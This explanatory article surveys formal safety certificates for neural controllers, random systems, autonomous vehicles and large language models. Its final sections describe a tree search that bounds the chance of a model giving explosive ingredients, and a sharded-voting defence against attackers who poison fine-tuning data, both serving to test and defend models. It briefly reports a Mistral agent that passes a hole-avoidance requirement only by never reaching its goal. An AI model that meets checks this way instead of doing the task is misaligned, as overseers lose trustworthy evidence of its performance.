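In the spring example, the learner might first propose p² + v², which meets the last condition at every sample where the weight is moving. The solver would then return a counterexample such as p = 1, v = 0, and the next candidate would have to decrease there too.

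Bad samples or poor training waste time but do no other harm, because a candidate is accepted only after an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver has approved it. An SMT solver decides whether a formula, here one about real numbers, has a solution. If a violating state exists, a correct solver cannot report that there is none.

When the loop fails, the system may still be safe. Edwards and colleagues note that every safe system has a barrier function of their type, but the chosen network may be too small to express it, or the solver too slow to check it. An older approach, sum-of-squares optimisation, finds polynomial certificates efficiently, but it needs polynomial equations, and they criticise it as numerically sensitive and generally unsound.

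### FOSSIL and its successor

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues released the loop as a tool, described in *FOSSIL* (2021). Edwards, Peruffo and Abate extended the tool considerably in *Fossil 2.0* (2023).

| | FOSSIL 1.0 | FOSSIL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Stability, safety | Also convergence from a given region, convergence or arrival while avoiding unsafe states, and staying after arrival |
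| Time | Continuous | Continuous or discrete |
| Controllers | None | Trained together with the certificate |
| Solvers | Z3, dReal | Z3, dReal, CVC5 |

Edwards and colleagues, who developed the software, report that the first version was faster and more robust in their own benchmark comparisons than a sum-of-squares tool and a rival neural method.

The new version trains a controller by rewarding it for steering the state towards the origin, but the reward doesn't guarantee that it will do so from every state. The solver then checks the certificate against the system under that controller. Many control engineers instead look for a function showing that a suitable action exists in every state, and use a separate program to find the action while the system runs.

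The tool paper's introductory example shows how strict the conditions are. In this example, x₀ changes at the rate x₁ − x₀³ and x₁ at the rate −x₀. The settings specify a quadratic Lyapunov function on a disc of radius 1, with five hidden units and 1,000 samples. Taken literally, this cannot succeed, because near the origin the cubic term is tiny and the state moves almost in circles, so every quadratic function rises or stays constant somewhere. Quadratic functions do work if the solver may skip a small disc around the origin, but they then prove only that the state gets close to the origin.

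### When chance moves the system

FOSSIL's systems are deterministic. If random gusts push a drone, no useful certificate function will decrease in value at every step. The certificate is therefore a supermartingale, whose value may rise by chance but not on average.

A random walk starts at 0, moves up by 1 with probability 0.4 and down by 1 with probability 0.6, and is unsafe at 10. The function V(x) = 1.5^(x−10) is never negative and equals 1 at the unsafe position. A step up multiplies V by 1.5 and a step down divides it by 1.5, so the expected multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6/1.5 = 1, and the expected value of V stays constant.

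If the walk stops when it reaches 10, the expected value of V after any number of steps is still V(0) = 1.5⁻¹⁰, or about 0.017. Let q be the probability that the walk has reached 10 by then. V is 1 at 10, so those cases contribute q to the expected value, and q is therefore at most 0.017. This holds for any number of steps, so the chance of ever being unsafe is also at most 0.017. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, state the general rule, Ville's inequality, that a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

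In this example the bound is exact. The function 1.2^(x−10) is also a certificate, with an expected multiplier of 0.98, but it gives a bound of 0.16, nearly ten times the true risk. With 1.6 as the base, the multiplier is 1.015, so the proof fails. A learner therefore has to find a function that meets the conditions and keeps the bound close to the true risk.

A proof that a system will reach a goal requires V to fall on average by at least a fixed amount per step. The walk moves down by 0.2 per step on average, so V = x + 5 proves that it reaches −5 with probability 1, after at most 25 steps on average.

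Much of the work on neural controllers in random environments comes from a different group, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić. They published neural supermartingales for stability in 2022 and for reach-avoid requirements, with learned controllers, in 2023. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) restates the reach-avoid conditions. To prove success with probability at least p, the certificate function V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe states, which is 20 for p = 0.95. Below that level, V must fall on average by a fixed amount per step until the system reaches the target. This one function covers both reaching the target and avoiding the unsafe states, and it applies directly to the learned controllers that FOSSIL handles only without randomness. The two lines of research now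 overlap, and Giacobbe, Henzinger and Žikelić wrote the monitoring paper with two others.

### Requirements with no end

Some requirements concern what a system keeps doing. In 2024, Abate, Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy introduced certificates for all ω-regular requirements, a class that includes everything expressible in linear temporal logic. An automaton turns such a requirement into pairs of sets, A and B, with the rule that a run which visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, restate the conditions on the certificate W, called a Streett supermartingale:

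- W is never negative.
- In A but outside B, W falls on average by at least a fixed amount ε.
- Outside both sets, W does not rise on average.

W may rise by any amount in B. It works like a budget that every visit to A reduces and only visits to B can refill. Without further visits to B, continued visits to A would exhaust the budget, so visits to A must eventually stop.

For example, suppose a robot patrols within 20 steps of its charger. When its battery is low, it heads for the charger, and each move takes it one step closer with probability 0.8 and one step further away with probability 0.2. A is "battery low" and B is "at the charger". Let W be 20 while the battery is fine, 0 at the charger, and the distance to the charger while the battery is low. While the battery is low, W falls by 0.6 per step on average, so the robot recharges with probability 1 each time it needs to. When it leaves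 the charger, W jumps back to 20, which the rules allow.

These certificates prove only that a requirement holds with probability 1. In 2025 the same three authors published versions that give a lower bound on the probability when it is below 1. Henzinger, Kaushik Mallik, Pouya Sadeghi and Žikelić also published certificates for this purpose that year.

### Does a certificate always exist?

A requirement can hold with probability 1 and still have no Streett supermartingale. Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy (2026), in *Complete ω-regular Supermartingale Certificates*, use the example of a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, but the coin is biased against the gambler whenever the gambler is in debt. If the chance of winning a bet while in debt is 0.4, a gambler who owes $1 has a two-in-three chance of ever getting out of debt.

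Every gambler ends up in debt for good with probability 1, because betting on a fair coin eventually leads to debt, and each time there is at least a one-in-three chance of never getting out. But a Streett supermartingale exists only if the expected number of visits to A before B is finite. Here A is being solvent and B is empty. The expected time until a fair coin puts the gambler in debt is infinite, so no Streett supermartingale exists.

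The new proof rule deals with this by dividing the problem. For a single pair A and B, it needs two regions:

- I is a region in which the system should remain.
- J is a part of I, outside A, from which the chance of ever returning to A stays below some number less than 1.

Suppose that from every state in I, the system reaches B, reaches J or leaves I with probability 1. Then the requirement holds with at least the probability that the system stays in I forever. In the casino example, I contains every state and J is the set of debt states, so that probability is 1.

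Suitable regions provably exist whenever a requirement holds with probability 1. If it holds with a smaller probability q, then for any ε > 0 there are regions that give a lower bound of at least q − ε on the probability. This also holds for continuous systems. However, proving that a system is certain to reach a set of states needs a separate certificate, and complete rules for that certificate are known only when the system's states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The full result therefore covers programs with unbounded counters, but does not yet cover continuous states such as a drone's position.

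It is also an existence theorem, so a certificate may exist but be far too complicated for a small network or a solver to handle. ARIA partly funded the work, which settles whether the search for a certificate can be worthwhile in principle.

### Certificates from reinforcement learning

Abate and colleagues say that no data-driven method yet constructs certificates for general ω-regular requirements in random systems. They propose constructing these certificates with reinforcement learning, which already estimates each state's value, the expected discounted reward from that state onward. With the right rewards, these values form a certificate.

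One of their examples is a number that starts at 100, halves at every step and then shifts by up to 0.1 at random. It has to settle between −1 and 1 without first falling below −1. Suppose the system earns 1 per step once the number has settled, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the highest possible value is 10. Settling takes seven steps, so the starting value is 10 × 0.9⁷, or 4.78. Let W be 10 minus the value. W starts at 5.22, falls to 4.69 and then 4.10, and reaches 0 when the number settles.

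Their first theorem generalises this. Rewards go to states in B and to states from which the system will never visit A or B again. If the policy meets the requirement with probability 1, and the expected time to the next reward is bounded, then the highest possible value minus the actual value is a Streett supermartingale.

This design requires knowing in advance which states the system can never leave. The second theorem avoids that requirement with a design that rewards visits to B, penalises visits to A outside B, and discounts only at those visits. The reward must be large enough compared with the penalty, for example at least 8.4 times as large with a discount factor of 0.99 and at most seven expected visits to A before B.

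The researchers tested both designs on a slippery 20-by-20 grid with eight requirements. For each requirement, they took one policy that meets it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. The conditions held for all eight good policies and none of the bad ones. PRISM independently computed the probability of meeting the requirement as 1 for the good policies and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the bad ones.

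This confirms the theorems on finite models but doesn't test the proposed use. The researchers computed the values exactly from known probabilities, without learning. A trained network would only approximate them. With a discount factor of 0.9, W falls by just 0.006 per step at a distance of 50 steps from the reward, so an error slightly larger than that could break the condition. A solver would still have to check the result.

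### Proof by samples

That check is the main obstacle to scaling. Certificates avoid the exponential number of cells in an abstraction, but the solver has to handle the network, the controller and the dynamics together over a continuous region, which can become very slow as the number of variables grows. Abate calls the need for scalable solutions acute.

He points to work with Luke Rickard and Kostas Margellos that does not need a solver. Their method uses the same samples to train the certificate and to give a statistical guarantee. It requires only observed behaviour, not equations. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", for example that the certificate fails on at most 1% of new runs, with 99% confidence.

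A certificate will look good on the samples used to fit it, so a bound that reuses those samples must account for this bias. The guarantee is weaker than a solver's because it allows a small share of bad runs and holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### When the model is wrong

A solver's proof depends just as much on the equations. If the walk steps up with probability 0.42 instead of 0.4, V(x) = 1.5^(x−10) rises by 1.7% per step on average and no longer proves a bound. The true risk becomes 4.0%, more than double the 1.7% certified for 0.4. The more cautious certificate 1.2^(x−10) gives a bound of 16%, which holds for any upward probability up to 0.45. An engineer can therefore accept a looser bound in order to tolerate errors in the equations.

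Mallik and Žikelić handle a family of MDPs at once. They treat an unknown quantity as a part of the state that never changes, and let the certificate depend on it. For the walk with upward probability r below 0.5, the function ((1 − r)/r)^(x−10) gives a bound for each r. The bound is 1.7% at r = 0.40, 4.0% at r = 0.42 and 13% at r = 0.45. Their main theorem is that the family meets a requirement exactly when the enlarged model does, so existing kinds of certificate also work for families.

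Their program uses an SMT solver to search for polynomial certificates, and divides the range of unknown values into parts where the requirement holds and parts where it fails. They ran it on random walks over continuous positions. The two worked examples are weaker evidence than the theorem. In both, a controller adds between 0 and 0.6 to a position, which also shifts by an unknown amount u and by noise that averages −0.25.

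- The first example proves that the position reaches 90 with probability at least 0.9 when u is at least 0.25. But at full push the position then advances by at least 0.1 at every step, so it is certain to arrive and the probabilities are not needed.
- The second claims that when u lies between −0.25 and −0.125, the position stays at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1, whatever the controller does. At full push, however, the position rises by at least 0.1 per step on average. The printed certificate rises with it and so breaks its own condition.

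The second example must contain a mistake, although the theorem does not depend on it.

Families of systems help only if the real system belongs to one of them. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore monitor the certificate after deployment. A valid certificate's value can rise by chance, so a single step gives little evidence. Their monitor bets against the certificate over many steps and raises an alarm if its winnings grow too large.

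For example, a robot might approach a target in small steps and, according to its model, slip back a quarter of the time. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of its wealth on each step. A slip multiplies its wealth by 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875. If the model is right, the monitor's expected wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality its wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. On an unexpected slope where the robot slips half the time, the monitor's wealth typically grows by about 10% per step and passes 20 after about 32 steps.

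The limit on false alarms is proven, but detection depends on how strong the violation is and how often the system encounters it. The table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm in three simulated systems: a heated building, a set of tanks, and a standard controller with weakened feedback. The "uniform" monitor weighs all past observations equally, while the "local" monitor gives more weight to observations from similar states.

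| Change to the system | Uniform | Local | Median delay, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 3,043 observations |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Controller, 5% weaker feedback | 19 | 16 | Under half detected |
| Controller, 20% weaker feedback | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

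The building and the tanks violate the condition only in some states, and a monitor that averages over all states misses this completely. Even the local monitor needs hundreds or thousands of observations, which may be too many if the danger is a collision in the next few seconds. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate still holds. An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, which does not imply that the system is about to fail. Giacobbe and colleagues leave it to future work to decide what the controller should do after an alarm.

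## What the guarantees establish for autonomous vehicles

Oxford's Mobile Autonomy programme, which ran from 2015 to 2021, based its demonstrations on physical robots, and Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mobile Autonomy* gives a self-driving car as an example. Kwiatkowska worked on safety and trust. According to the University of Oxford, she wanted to guarantee, for example, that a robot's software does not crash during a parking manoeuvre and that a rescue robot can locate a victim precisely. Her team planned to build such checks into the robots' sensing, vision and planning. Her *Research Overview* lists the verification of neural networks and the model checking of social trust as research under the grant. The programme covered only basic and early applied research, so it could not realistically have produced a certified car.

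Two studies from her group come closer to a real journey. In one, a neural network steers a simulated car, and in the other, a robot moves through a crowd.

### Steering with a Bayesian network

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) describes Bayesian neural networks trained to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Each network receives a 64-by-48-pixel greyscale image from one front camera and outputs a steering angle. The researchers estimate the probability that the car stays within set boundaries for a fixed period by running the simulator many times and counting the runs in which it does. They call this probability "probabilistic safety", but here the term refers to the car's path, not to a share of the networks in the posterior.

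Estimating this probability to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of a larger error, requires more than ln(2/γ)/(2θ²) runs. At 95% confidence, that is 738 runs for an error of 0.05 and about 1.8 million for an error of 0.001. The paper reports errors of 0.05 but gives neither the number of runs nor the confidence level.

In one scenario, the car starts about 10 metres from a roundabout and has to take the first exit. The training data came only from clear weather at noon, but the tests also covered other weather. The network trained by variational inference stayed within the boundaries with probability 0.91. The one trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gave a richer estimate of uncertainty, did so with probability 0.766. The researchers attribute the lower figure to that network's wide variance.

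Monte Carlo dropout was perfect in the training weather but failed badly in rain. Its overall score was 0.87 excluding rain and 0.58 including it, as expected if a third of the runs were in rain and all of those failed. If a tenth of the runs were in rain instead, the same car would score 0.78. The guarantee therefore depends on the mix of weather the tester chooses.

In the other scenario, a stationary vehicle blocks the road 40 metres ahead. Suppose 55 of 100 networks drawn from the posterior steer left and 45 steer right. Michelmore and colleagues use the most common steering angle, because averaging the angles would send the car almost straight into the obstacle. They measure confidence as the share of networks whose angles are close to the chosen one, which is 0.55 here. The car slows down and alerts the operator if confidence is below 0.7, and brakes and prompts the operator to take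 over if it is below 0.6. It also slows down if a second measure of uncertainty is high.

With these rules, the probability of avoiding a collision in unfamiliar conditions rose from 0.00 to 0.90, which still leaves one run in ten ending in a collision. In familiar conditions the probability was 1.00, and the car never asked for help. The researchers chose the warning thresholds after watching how uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle in earlier runs, so the 0.90 is weak evidence about other kinds of obstacle.

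### Error bands around pedestrians

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents the crowd planner that Kwiatkowska described in her 2025 talk. The planner predicts each pedestrian's position for the next three steps and puts a safety margin around each prediction.

With an accepted miss rate of 5%, the calibration works like this:

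1. The program keeps the last 30 prediction errors and sorts them by size.
2. It sets the band's radius to the k-th smallest error, where k is 31(1 − λ), rounded up.
3. If the pedestrian turns out to be inside the band, λ rises by 0.00004. If not, λ falls by 0.00076, which eventually makes the bands wider.

The two adjustments balance when exactly 5% of the bands miss. In the researchers' example, λ is about 0.0495, so k is 30 and the radius is the largest recent error, 0.736 grid cells. The program would switch to the second-largest error only after about 375 correct bands in a row, so in the short run the bands adapt mainly because old errors drop out of the list.

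A shield then blocks moves that might bring the robot too close to a pedestrian. Suppose the robot must stay 2 cells away, and the bands have radii of 0.736 for one step ahead and 1.329 for two. Adding each radius to the 2 cells gives required distances of 2.74 and 3.33 cells from the pedestrian's predicted position. If the robot went east and then north, it would be 4.76 cells away after the first move but only 2.74 after the second, so the shield blocks the move north. The robot's sensors locate it only to within a block of four cells, so a move has to be safe from every cell where the robot might be. Each move must also leave a safe one for the next step.

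Sheng and colleagues tested the planner on a grid with recorded pedestrian movements, using a buffer of half a cell. The table shows results for the most crowded version of each scene, averaged over 100 runs. The middle columns give the share of time the robot kept this buffer from pedestrians.

| Scene | Pedestrians | No shield | Shield without bands | Shield with bands | Closest approach with bands |
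|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 0.42 |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 0.60 |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 0.25 |

The shield with bands met the 95% target in every scene and added only 0.07 seconds to each planning step. In the densest crowd, though, the robot took 74 seconds to reach its destination instead of 40.

The guarantee covers the share of time that a robot keeps its distance, not the share of trips it completes without getting too close. A robot that keeps its distance 95% of the time can be too close for three minutes in every hour. If the closest approaches are measured in grid cells, as the buffer is, most runs in the GC scene must have broken the requirement at least once, because the average closest approach was only half the buffer.

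The theorem also describes a long-run average. For a run of T steps, the guaranteed share is about 0.95 − 63.5/T if λ starts at 0.05. This is only about 31% over 100 steps, and it takes more than 6,000 steps to come within one percentage point of 95%. The measured results are much better, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

The proof also assumes that the robot knows every pedestrian's exact position, that its estimate of its own position is nearly perfect, and that a safe move always exists, though a dense crowd could leave the robot without one. Recorded pedestrians also can't react to the robot by stepping aside or stopping in front of it, as real ones might.

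### From one decision to a whole trip

Suppose a proof shows that each decision a car makes is right with probability 0.999. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in 100 seconds. For the car to have a 0.999 chance of getting them all right, each decision would need to be right with probability of about 0.999999.

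Real errors are not independent, because a network that misreads a sign in one frame will probably misread it in the next. The same error probability per decision is therefore compatible with different chances of a trip without errors. That chance could be as high as 0.999 if all the errors fall in the same few trips, but it is zero if every trip contains exactly one. A wrong decision also does not always cause a crash, since the car may correct it a moment later.

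Methods that bound a whole path, such as the reach-avoid calculations for the sliding puck, avoid this problem, but they have worked only on small models. A robustness certificate covers even less. A proof that no small sticker changes how a network classifies one photograph of a road sign does not cover a photograph of the same sign taken from a metre further along the road.

Much of what can go wrong on a road also lies outside the proofs, although the Oxford researchers have tried to include some of it:

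- **Weather.** Michelmore and colleagues sampled different weather in the simulator, which is how they found the failure in rain. The planning games with neural perception leave weather out.
- **Sensor faults.** Sheng and colleagues include noise in the robot's own position, and patch certification covers a partly hidden sign. Neither deals with a broken camera or a detector that misses a pedestrian.
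- **Unmodelled road users.** The pedestrian–vehicle game allows for a pedestrian who wants to cause a crash, and conformal prediction needs no theory of how people walk. But neither model has a place for a police officer whose signals change what the car is supposed to do.
- **Changed software.** A proof about a network's weights lapses when the company retrains the network. The driving and crowd studies don't address this. A monitor like the one by Giacobbe and colleagues might reveal that a certificate no longer fits, but someone would still have to produce a new one.

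### Driving records

Operators of driverless cars rely on crash records instead. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By the company's own count, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

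These records include the effects of weather, faults and other road users, which the proofs leave out. They also show that a figure like 0.999 per decision is far below what a car needs. At 20 miles an hour and ten decisions a second, a car makes 1.8 billion decisions in a million miles, so Waymo's rate in the independent study is about one crash per 1.4 billion decisions.

A driving record is poor evidence about very rare events. Even if some kind of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, that would show with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about 1.1 times per 100 million miles. The record may also come from older versions of the car. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes firm conclusions difficult.

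A good average can also hide a repeated failure in one situation. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. There were no injuries or collisions. But similar incidents had led to a pause in May, and the state's regulator said cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo's corrections.

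A proof that a vehicle never enters a closed lane would be useful because it would cover closures that no car has met yet. To state this requirement formally, an engineer would have to define every arrangement of cones, signs and patrol cars that closes a lane, in terms of what the sensors receive. This is a harder version of the old problem of specifying what a car looks like.

### What British regulators ask for

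The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to publish safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten, based on the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. They include obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks and responding safely to the emergency services, the two things that went wrong in California.

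The department expects evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, partly because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one. Collision figures would also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. A planned United Nations regulation would require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The draft principles do not require a formal proof, but a proof could support a claim in a safety case.

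Most of this is not yet in force. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the principles would come before it in 2027, and the law firm CMS expects the full system, including authorisation, in the second half of that year. A permit scheme that allows pilots without a safety driver opened in May 2026. Burges Salmon, another law firm, explains that operators also need vehicle approval and a separate registration.

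London's first robotaxi service began in September under older rules, when nobody had completed the new permit process, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. The article describes a fleet of fewer than 20 cars, each with a licensed driver who is legally responsible for it throughout the journey.

### Uses short of a certified car

No safety case for a vehicle in public service is known to rely on proofs like those from Oxford. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo cites its safety data as validation of its approach to AI. Kwiatkowska acknowledged in her 2025 talk that adoption of certification was lagging as models grew more complex, and that safety assurance needs more than verification.

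The methods are already useful for finding faults before a car reaches the road. Engineers can investigate the images of red traffic lights that the search made a network classify as green, and they can use a low score in simulated rain to decide where to collect more training data, as Michelmore and colleagues suggest. A shield can also restrict an unverified planner while adding little computing time.

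Proofs are most promising for small parts of a car with a clear job. For instance, an engineer could prove that an emergency braking system always brakes when the measured gap to an obstacle is shorter than the stopping distance. The car would still depend on its sensors to measure the gap correctly.

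## What can be certified about large language models

Large language models are harder to certify than a program that controls a car's brakes. They have billions of weights, whereas the braking program can be small. An engineer can also specify exactly when a car must brake, but there is no agreed formal definition of the "harmless" answers that developers want from language models.

The bounding methods for image classifiers also give loose bounds for the attention layers in these models. An attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens (words or parts of words) using weights that add up to 1. Suppose two earlier tokens both carry the value 10, and each weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The output is always 10, but a method that tracks each weight's range separately puts it between 6 and 14, and this looseness builds up over many layers. In a 2025 talk, Kwiatkowska listed loose bounds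 and complex architectures among the problems still facing verifiers. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition, which also use attention, had at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with three billion parameters has about 40,000 times as many.

Even a tight bound on one token would reveal little about a whole answer, because each token influences all the later ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

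Researchers have therefore aimed for narrower guarantees. Two of the results below come from Oxford. Abate co-wrote the work on searching for rare harmful answers, and Kwiatkowska co-wrote the study of dishonest raters. Her former student Matthew Wicker, now at Imperial College London, co-wrote the work on poisoned training data. Researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo did the model checking, using PRISM or its modelling language. The certificates for reading comprehension come from researchers outside both Oxford groups.

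### Text generation as a Markov chain

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Generation from a fixed prompt is therefore a Markov chain in which each state is the text so far, but the full chain is far too large to build. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the most likely tokens at each step, adding tokens until they cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number. All other tokens lead to a dead end. Their program writes the chain in PRISM's language, and the model checker Storm checks it.

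The chains had 11 to 260,351 states and covered the next 2 to 10 tokens. After "The player won because", Mistral-7B's next five tokens leaned male with probability 3.65% and female with probability 0.30%. After the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B closely reproduced the original text with probability 33%, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B.

These figures are exact for the shortened chain but only minimums for the model itself. In the Mistral test, the chain kept tokens covering 80% of the probability at each step, so after five tokens it might cover only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total probability. A result of zero would therefore not prove that the model never produces such text. The largest chain also took more than six hours to encode and another seven to build and check. Longer texts need much larger chains, which cover less of the probability. If three tokens cover 90% of the probability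 at every step, a 20-token chain has about 3.5 billion possible sequences and covers only 12% of the probability.

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) also calculate an upper bound from the unexplored part in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. Suppose a model plans how to machine a metal part. It starts correctly with milling with probability 0.90, starts incorrectly with drilling with probability 0.08, and spreads the other 0.02 over unlikely tokens. After milling, it finishes correctly with probability 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 over unlikely tokens. The explored correct plan has probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the unexplored tokens have a total probability of 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.065. Anywhere from none to all of that 0.065 could lead to correct plans, so the true probability of a correct plan lies between 0.855 and 0.92.

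They applied this to a small GPT-2 model that plans machining steps, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens and 7,840 possible parts as inputs. The program ignored tokens with a probability below 0.5% and stopped after 20 tokens. PRISM checked 37,554 chains, one for each combination of test part and model version. The last column of the table shows the share of parts for which the plan was proved at least 90% likely to put its steps in the conventional order, with shaping first and finishing last.

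| Share of parts used in training | Accuracy | Well-formed plan, at least | Average states | Parts passing the order test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 12.8% | 934 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 84.5% | 16 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 90.7% | 16 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 94.9% | 16 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 97.4% | 18 | 100% |

Accuracy measures only the plan produced by always choosing the most likely token. If a user samples from the version trained on 15% of the parts, the proof guarantees a well-formed plan only 90.7% of the time. The other 9.3% may include good plans as well as bad ones. For the version trained on 70%, Spieker and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.9% or so to valid alternative plans, but this is a guess because the chain doesn't cover those plans. The order test is more informative because it distinguishes between versions that all score 100% on accuracy.

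A larger test used an 87-million-parameter model that writes molecules as strings of text, and a chemistry program checked the strings. The chains averaged 13,150 states and took about eight minutes each to build. For 110 of the 200 prompts, no complete string in the chain described a valid molecule. For the other 90, complete strings had an average probability of 25%, and valid ones 8%.

A language model can also act as the policy in an MDP. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state to the model in words, ask it for an action and follow the possible outcomes. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The resulting Markov chains had 4 to 691 states, and Storm could check them exactly.

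In one task, an agent has to cross a slippery frozen lake of 16 cells without falling into a hole. Four of the five small open models fell in with probability 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in. But its chain has only four states, and the shortest route to the goal crosses seven cells, so it never reaches the goal either. The chain's size is consistent with an agent that always tries to go up and slides back and forth along the top edge. This agent satisfies a safety requirement that covers only the holes. The results cover only one wording of the prompt and a model with no memory of earlier steps.

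### Sampling and searching for rare failures

Sampling works on a model of any size, even if the tester sees only its answers. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 independent prompts from some distribution and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

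This limit holds only for that distribution of prompts, and someone trying to break the model will choose others. It also depends on how reliably the judge detects failures. If the judge misses a fifth of them, the same result supports only a weaker limit of 0.125%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million answers without a failure.

The distribution can still cover far more than a fixed test set. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, generate prompts from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. If a graph records that a drug blocks a protein and that the protein contributes to a disease, for example, a question might ask which disease the drug could treat. The generator can also add distracting passages and swap in synonyms. The researchers use sampled prompts to compute high-confidence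 bounds on the probability of a correct answer in precision medicine and general knowledge. They found that this natural noise exposed previously unknown weaknesses. The bounds apply to new questions from the same generator, but a doctor's questions may be quite different.

When failures are very rare, a sample of practical size usually contains none, so it gives a lower bound of zero on the failure rate. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead search the tree of possible answers to one prompt. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.02, and then continues harmfully with probability 0.5. Finding all of these harmful continuations proves that the probability of harm is at least 0.01, and exploring more branches can only raise this bound.

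The program chooses where to look by comparing the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. The average difference gives a direction associated with harm, and the program favours branches that are both likely and close to this direction. If the direction is misleading, the bound is weaker but still valid.

One prompt asked a three-billion-parameter Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 1.7 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 4.9%. That bound corresponds to a sample of only about 73 answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a larger sample would achieve. For Microsoft's Phi-4, with a prompt about authorised use, the best lower bound was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which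 is too small to matter in practice.

A lower bound can prove that a model is capable of harm, but proving it safe requires a low upper bound. For the Llama prompt, the true probability could be anywhere between one in 1.7 million and about one in 20.

The test for harm was also crude, because it counted any answer that named one of three chemicals, even in a warning. But it meets the proof's requirement that a harmful answer still count as harmful however it continues, since later text cannot remove a forbidden word. Nazeri and colleagues also allow human or AI judges, but these may reverse their verdict when an alarming opening turns into a refusal. The search could then count harm that the full answer does not contain.

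### Guarantees about training data and raters

An attacker who adds examples to a model's training data may be able to control some of its later behaviour. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, limit this control without analysing the network. They split the data for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) into separate shards, train one model on each, and have the models vote on every output. A poisoned example affects only one shard, so it can change at most one vote.

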